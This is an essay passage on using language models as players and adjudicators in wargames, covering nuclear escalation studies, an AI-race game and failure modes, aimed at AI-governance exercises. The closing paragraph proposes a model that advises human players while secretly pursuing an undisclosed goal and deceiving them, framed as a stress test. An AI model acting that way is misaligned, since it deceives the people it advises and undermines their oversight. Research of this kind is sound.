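*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) applied this approach to language. It tested nine models on three scenarios in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination, for a total of 3,240. Some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). A researcher who wrote the Chinese team's brief in Chinese, for realism, might therefore change how often the team signs a treaty and mistake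 an effect of language for an effect of China's interests.

Researchers also need to check that the runs in a large archive are real. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, started from an archive of 3,615 games. Of these, 2,185 were certainly real, 1,160 appeared to be mock output from a stand-in program, and 270 were uncertain. None of the 1,043 games in Danish or Chinese was certainly real.

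### Players and adjudicators

A language model can play an actor, such as China, and decide what it attempts, or it can take the facilitator's job of deciding whether the attempt works. An overly aggressive player is fairly easy to spot in the transcript. But if the facilitator's rulings rest on the false assumption that companies can always hide a data centre from inspectors, treaties will fail in run after run, and the failures will look like evidence that treaties don't work.

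Researchers can avoid this by having ordinary software resolve every move under fixed rules. That is difficult in an AI-governance game, where a player may invent a new law or kind of inspection and somebody has to judge its effects. Some organisers already give models part of this work. War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, reports that a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year.

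James Moorhouse, an Australian wargamer who favours using models, warns in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that their rulings can sound right but be wrong, and that the rulings depend heavily on how the organiser frames a question. If the same model plays the actors and adjudicates, its assumptions affect both the moves and the rulings. For example, a model that assumes companies can hide research will try it when playing Alphabet and allow it when adjudicating. Organisers could ask several different models to estimate the odds of success and look closely at any ruling on which the estimates differ.

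### The studies of 2024

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight invented nations. All five models escalated to some degree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions and when peaceful options were available. In rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. But no people played the same game, so the results don't show whether humans would have escalated less.

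*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts, who played a fictional US–China crisis in teams. The models then simulated the teams' responses. Over two moves with 21 possible actions, the models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

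The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. In those discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to one another. The simulations also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences. That would be a serious fault in a game about AI, because beliefs about risk divided the American players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises.

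Both studies used models that are several generations old, so their figures are a poor guide to current models. Their questions about how models compare with humans and how sensitive they are to instructions still apply.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The win counts in the table exclude each model's game against a copy of itself.

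| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule for random accidents escalated a move that was already extreme.

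GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. But Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines. A time-limited struggle for a regime's survival differs from an open-ended alliance dispute in other ways too, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Human players in AI games may also behave differently because they know when the session will end.

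No model ever made a concession, which is the result that matters most for AI governance. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, so a player choosing at random would have picked one about 27 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose even the smallest concession when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them to choose, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

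An AI treaty requires each side to give something up. If models are reluctant to make concessions, a thousand simulated treaty talks might end without an agreement, and that result would reflect the models' behavior rather than that of Washington and Beijing.

### The model, the goal or the menu?

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they ran their own game. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute, in three versions of the game, each run a few times.

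1. Both sides set their own aims. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.
3. Red had an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms. This version led to nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation more than any disposition of the model does. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it more likely that models escalate because they learn from texts with a lot about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about de-escalation. Both could be right, since an instruction to win a dispute may lead a model to draw on those texts.

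League and Dawson admit that a few runs per version can't settle this. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players began without assigned goals, and they wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, but the menu is a plausible explanation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offered its models 30 actions, 15 of them violent, and acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression.

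Using language models as players makes the missing experiment practical. Testing every combination of two kinds of goal, two ways of choosing moves and two models would require eight versions of the game, or 800 games at 100 runs each. If escalation varied with the goal in both models and with both ways of choosing moves, League and Dawson's explanation would look much stronger.

Until someone does this, an AI-governance game with model players will be hard to interpret. A model told to win Intelligence Rising might race only because of that instruction, and the same model might choose a treaty if told to keep its country secure.

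### Races between AI companies

There seems to be no published study yet in which language models play governments and AI companies negotiating over AI. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) is the closest. In it, seven models play companies in a simplified AI race, with no governments or negotiation.

In each round, every company secretly chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The leader receives 100 points, or the leaders share them if they are level. But a winner may lose everything, with a probability of

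maximum risk × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The maximum risk is 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Companies also earn a few points each round, and unsafe development always earns more.

Suppose a two-company race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both companies always choose safety, each ends with 59 points. If one makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Its expected score rises to about 99, and its rival gets 8.6. If both are always unsafe, each can expect only 6.8. Each company therefore still has a reason to defect, even when a reckless race would be disastrous for everyone.

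Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could change their later choices, even with the same rules. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development also responded differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Two models with the same overall rate could therefore lead to opposite predictions about how a company reacts to a competitor's safety pledge.

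These findings are exploratory, and most of the other evidence comes from military crises, so it may not apply to AI governance. A nuclear crisis gives players little time and a familiar set of threats, while AI governance also involves companies, elections and years of inspections. Models that never concede in a war over territory might exchange concessions easily in talks about data centres. *TradeWar* (2026) comes closer by having models negotiate over trade, but it describes its scope as non-predictive.

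Researchers don't always check whether simulated people behave like real ones. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated societies, 15 of which judged their simulations only by whether they seemed plausible. To test a model fairly, researchers need conflicts that were settled after its training. The disputes that Green's students acted out would be an obvious choice, but a model may have read how they ended, and might recognise them even with the names disguised.

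### Five ways to fail

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists five failure modes of open-ended wargames that use language models. The table gives an invented AI governance example of each.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A ministry that already opposes a treaty tries several briefs, keeps the one under which treaties fail and presents its own preference as the simulation's result. |
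| Adjudication opacity | A model rules that inspectors overlook a secret data centre, and nobody can establish why. |
| Role collapse | The models playing Beijing, Washington and Alphabet all begin to argue like the same American policy analyst. |
| Escalation through adjudication | The United States delays a shipment of chips. The adjudicator calls it a blockade, and China responds to a blockade. |
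| Failure of strategic imagination | In 1,000 runs, the players propose only treaties that researchers have already published. |

Human games can also have all five problems. A facilitator can exaggerate a delayed shipment, and Western players may give China a Western analyst's reasoning. Using models may not fix that last problem, since *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations. A model adjudicator's mistake can also affect more games than a facilitator's, because the model can repeat it in every run.

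Matlin concludes that no such game should inform policy without an auditable safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that outsiders can check. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that may influence real decisions.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) objects that models don't reproduce people's oddities. Human players hold grudges against the facilitator, prefer some players to others and forget what they knew an hour ago. Cohen also argues that human players care about survival, while a model optimizes its output for its goal.

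There is some evidence that language models can play the actors. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. The AI behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the allied side, but it was poor at representing leaders' psychology, friction between institutions and the volatile decisions typical of Russia in a crisis.

Designers can imitate some of these oddities. Payne made the models' memories of old events fade but kept major betrayals vivid. But this builds in the designer's theory of how people remember, which may be wrong. Cohen's argument also has a weakness, because a student's grudge against a facilitator differs from a grudge a Chinese president would hold. Still, ordinary students predicted real decisions well when they acted out Green's disputes, and nobody has shown that models would do the same.

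### Searching for paths that people then play

The best reason to use models anyway is that a search for possible paths doesn't need realistic frequencies. Moorhouse proposes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, opposing moves and dice rolls, then holding a few well-designed human games on the branches that matter. A path that appears in only one run out of 1,000 is still useful if experienced people find it believable.

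Suppose an institute wants to know how a treaty could survive when neither government controls its companies. In the example grid, this is the cell where none of the patterns from Intelligence Rising settled. The institute runs 1,000 games from that position, using several models to reduce the risk that they all behave alike. In 940 games, the treaty collapses in familiar ways. The staff read the other 60 and find three in which American and Chinese companies write their own agreement and ask the governments to police it.

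Human groups then play from the turn before that agreement, without knowing what the models did. If every company player rejects such a deal, the institute has spent only a few afternoons on the test. If several groups reach a similar agreement, the institute has a new path to study, though no estimate of how likely that path is.

The search only works if the models come up with something unusual. To encourage this, organisers can borrow the one-in-ten rule for unlikely actions from the early version of Intelligence Rising, using a program to choose moments at random and require such a move. Before any people play, organisers can also use model players to look for loopholes in the rules, such as a way to keep a treaty and win through cyber power.

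Cohen's objection is much weaker for the role of the AIs, which a person plays in the *AI 2027* exercise. A language model's lack of human oddities may be an advantage in that role. It could advise the people playing presidents and company heads while pursuing a goal they don't know, which would also be close to the stress test that Matlin recommends. But a present-day model would be standing in for a much more capable system, so players who caught it deceiving them would have little reason to expect that they could catch the more capable one.
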